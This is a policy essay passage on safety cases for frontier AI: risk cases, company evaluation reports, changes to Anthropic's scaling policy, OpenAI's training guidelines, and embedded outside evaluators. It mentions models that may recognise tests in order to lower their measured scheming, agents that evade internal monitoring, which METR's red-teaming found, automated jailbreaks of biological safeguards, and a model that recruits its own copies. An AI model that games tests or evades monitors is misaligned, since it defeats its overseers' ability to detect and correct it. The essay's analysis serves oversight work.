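Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in 2011 that people tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they set out to prove, so engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. AI companies could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. A company whose last five models caused no disaster will be tempted to assume that the sixth is safe, even though it can do things that the others could not.

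Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators in effect put the system "on trial" by reading a risk case written by outsiders alongside the safety case. This is better than telling developers to be more objective, because it gives the outsiders a reason to look for what the developer missed. The Nimrod's adviser, by contrast, only had to check an existing written argument that the aircraft was safe.

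The outsiders would need money, access to the model and the test records, and a regulator able to tell which side is right. The evaluators now embedded at some companies are more likely than anyone else to have that access. Feakins and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases against the proposal. This objection seems weak, because a regulator could refuse to replace safety cases with risk cases and still benefit from reading both.

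The worry that regulators will give in to political pressure is harder to answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has pointed out that if the law requires whatever argument satisfies the regulator, officials have great freedom to decide what is good enough. Politicians can then press them to approve a weak case in the national interest. Fixed rules leave less room for this, though they may lock in the wrong precautions, as Buhl and colleagues warn.

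### Whether safety engineering is the right model

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that AI researchers were copying the wrong field. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are dangerous mainly because they are complicated, but engineers understand their many parts and can test them. An AI system may have only a few parts, but nobody understands the main one. The catastrophes that AI companies worry about also involve an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. People have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but he considers these attempts experimental.

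A measured failure rate is much less useful when an adversary is looking for failures. Engineers can estimate how often birds will hit an engine because birds don't look for its weak point. But if one of a building's thousand doors is unlocked, a visitor who tries a door at random gets in one time in a thousand, while a burglar who tries them all gets in every time.

Feakins and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that AI researchers have copied too little. They say some AI safety cases skip basic steps, besides starting too late. In the safety case template for hacking risks by Goemans and colleagues, for instance, evidence directly supports the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also point out that advocates of safety cases for AI cite their use in other industries as a reason to adopt them. That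 reason no longer applies if AI researchers adopt the name without the methods.

Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different parts of the work. Feakins and colleagues mostly want developers to list hazards before building a system, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. These steps are as sensible for deliberate attacks as for accidents. Shlegeris's point concerns how much confidence the evidence justifies at the end. Each side also concedes something to the other. Feakins and colleagues expect that many of their field's quantitative methods will be hard to apply to frontier AI, and they note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers. Shlegeris later granted that a safety case could in theory avoid treating the AI as an adversary, if the developer could show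 that it was not one.

The two approaches do differ on how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept what remains. That would be reasonable if the remaining failures occurred at random. But these rates were measured in tests, and a model could lower them by learning to recognise the tests.

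British regulators generally ask operators to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues propose using this principle to handle even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe, which would otherwise seem to rule out every deployment. But the principle gives much less guidance for AI than for an oil platform. When everyone could die, hardly any cost looks grossly excessive, and the answer depends on how likely people think the catastrophe is, which they already disagreed about.

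### Whether writing safety cases helps

Nobody has good data on whether safety cases prevent accidents, even in the industries that have used them longest. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and say that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners know the process firsthand, but they have also built careers on it, and they cannot easily know how many accidents would have happened without it.

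There is even less evidence for AI. In one informal survey of people working on AI safety cases, only two experts answered by email, Clymer and one who stayed anonymous. The other opinions were quotations from published work. The anonymous expert thought that safety cases would improve safety a lot and that companies should have to make them, but warned that a general-purpose model would need many of them and that it is hard to say how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

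Clymer's answers are more surprising, because he has done so much to promote safety cases. He expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. While working on safety cases, he realised that a model might turn against people only very rarely, but then persuade all its other copies to do the same. Testing would probably miss this, so he now thinks developers should use a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. But he thinks publishing a comprehensive safety case is more work than it is worth, and that ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company would be more useful. For near-term policy, he prefers risk reports, in which companies disclose the risks they observe without having to convince anyone that their systems are safe.

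Greenblatt expects the exercise to have the opposite effect on researchers, because it has them argue that a model is safe. Two people's impressions can't settle this, but the effect may depend on who is writing and why. Clymer was asking what it would take to show that some future system was safe, and no product launch depended on his answer. The Nimrod's safety case was for an aircraft already in service, and those writing it expected the aircraft to pass. A company that starts writing a month before launch is in much the same position.

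## How far AI companies follow the norm

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman reviewed the capability evaluation reports published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies usually gave the scores and then declared a model safe enough, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. Many of the scores looked high, especially in biology and hacking.

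### High scores and missing reasons

OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, but could not yet do so. It reported how its model o3 did on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think o3 was still safe, but it did not give one or say what scores would have changed its mind.

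The hacking evaluations had the same problem. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises to count as dangerous, but it did not say what score would. Deep Research, one of its systems, had scored 70 per cent without using the internet, and readers could not tell whether that was well below the limit or just short of it. Google DeepMind did not state a limit either, though its hacking scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible.

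Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' testers were getting worse performance from the models than users would. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, after giving the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. An increase of that size is not strange, because a model that succeeds at a task 15 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.85⁸). Users can often retry a task and keep the best result, so the higher score is a better guide to what they could do with the model.

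Meta's elicitation was worse. Other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with more effort, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The model was not dangerous, but Meta was wrong to think that its tests showed this. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the public history of its safety framework that some of its tests in 2024 left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

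Stein-Perlman wanted companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds. This is the mildest form of the norm, and he thought it should be easy to follow. He also wanted better elicitation and a way to hold companies to account, but accepted that these would take more effort.

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons. They could no longer argue that these models were too weak to pose a biological risk, so they had to show that their safeguards would block dangerous answers and that criminals could not steal the weights.

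Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for the first claim, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards. He found that companies either did not claim to be secure against theft by hacker groups or made doubtful claims. Anthropic did claim to be secure against them, but in May 2025, just before it had to meet its new security standard, it amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, while Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the old version. If he was right, Anthropic changed the criterion when it was about to miss it, which advance commitments are supposed to prevent.

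His newsletter seems to have stopped soon afterwards. About nine months later, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *AI Lab Watch*, still listed an issue from September 2025 as the latest.

### The same test in 2026

Anthropic now publishes much more of what Stein-Perlman asked for. It reports test results for its models, and in its Risk Report of August 2026 it also interprets them, says how confident it is and lists the limitations of its argument. Most of this was not public in June 2025.

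It is less clear what would change the company's mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework that took effect in July, defines the abilities that would call for stronger precautions. In AI research, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. These definitions are specific enough for outsiders to dispute, but Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

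In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research that applied at the time. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Anthropic's affirmative case

The February decision mattered because Anthropic's policy at the time required it to give the public an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed that threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the requirement, which was to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This was close to a safety case, though it covered only misalignment.

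Anthropic did not have to write a safety case for Opus 4.6 because it had judged the model to be below the threshold. It instead published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Its public history records no model that crossed the threshold before then.

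Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other companies did the same. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped that commitment and promised to publish Risk Reports, in which it explains how its models' capabilities, the threat models and its precautions fit together, estimates the overall risk, and says whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. In a Risk Report, unlike in a safety case, Anthropic could conclude that the risk is uncomfortably high and that it is going ahead anyway because stopping alone would make things worse.

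Anthropic defends the change with an argument much like Greenblatt's. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anyone who relied on the old commitment can fairly call this a broken promise. Anthropic had said it would act regardless of what its rivals did, and it now cites them as its reason for not doing so. Competition between AI companies was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first version. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced this change before it needed the exemption. If Greenblatt is right that no frontier company would pause alone, the old promise was also less reliable than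 it seemed. The public is probably better off knowing that, but it has lost a commitment it could have held the company to.

Anthropic's policy keeps the strict version of the norm as a recommendation for the whole industry. It lists Anthropic's own plans beside what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. At each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety, for example that its systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations even if other developers do not, but it does not promise to follow them alone. It has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

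Outside reviewers have had a larger role since February. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The July version requires at least one disinterested outside expert to review the reports once models cross the new threshold for AI research.

Anthropic has made uneven progress in looking for flaws in its own safety arguments. *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of safety targets it has met or dropped, lists a plan to test its alignment arguments thoroughly by 1 October. One likely method was to check whether its assessments could catch models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. In July, Anthropic was highly confident that it would achieve the parts of the goal that did not depend on interpretability. It retired the goal on 19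 October, having done these tests less extensively than it intended.

Anthropic did better with misuse. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it built an automated system to compete with them at bypassing its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while the humans had weeks or months. The company now has a much better way to test a control argument. The result also suggests that evidence from human attackers alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

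### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI moved towards safety cases the same year. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had announced a pause in some of its work and was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. OpenAI's decision is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's prediction, since neither company stopped developing models.

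On 28 September, OpenAI published training guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

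By applying the idea to training, OpenAI meets part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

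As written, OpenAI's guidelines let a single unconvinced executive block a deployment. The dissent report resembles a risk case, but its author and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. OpenAI does say that auditors must get enough access to verify the safety case. When it published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

A few days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit. Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Running like a British nuclear plant would include satisfying an outside regulator.

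OpenAI has since suggested that developers across the industry should have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI has not said exactly where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Like Anthropic, it argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

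Google DeepMind also relies on internal approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that under the company's 2025 framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. In September 2025 the company said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. It extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The published argument about scheming mentioned earlier shows that the company can write a detailed case, but outsiders have no say in whether a case is good enough.

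### Who checks the companies' reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of an employee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

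OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
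- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These could be the main premises of a safety case about scheming, so Apollo will be checking the kind of claim that a developer would otherwise ask the public to accept. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases.

Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. These terms make omissions hard to hide,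 but readers may still have to trust some conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged in September. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access agreed for it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

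Even limited outside testing has found serious gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes three weeks of tests of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A safety case that assumed complete monitoring would have been wrong, and it took outsiders with deep access to show this.

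The law requires less than the companies have promised. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, but they do not have to convince a regulator. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Neither makes a company wait for official approval before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to address both sets of rules, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law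 requires, but it is presumably as free to drop them as Anthropic was to drop the affirmative case.
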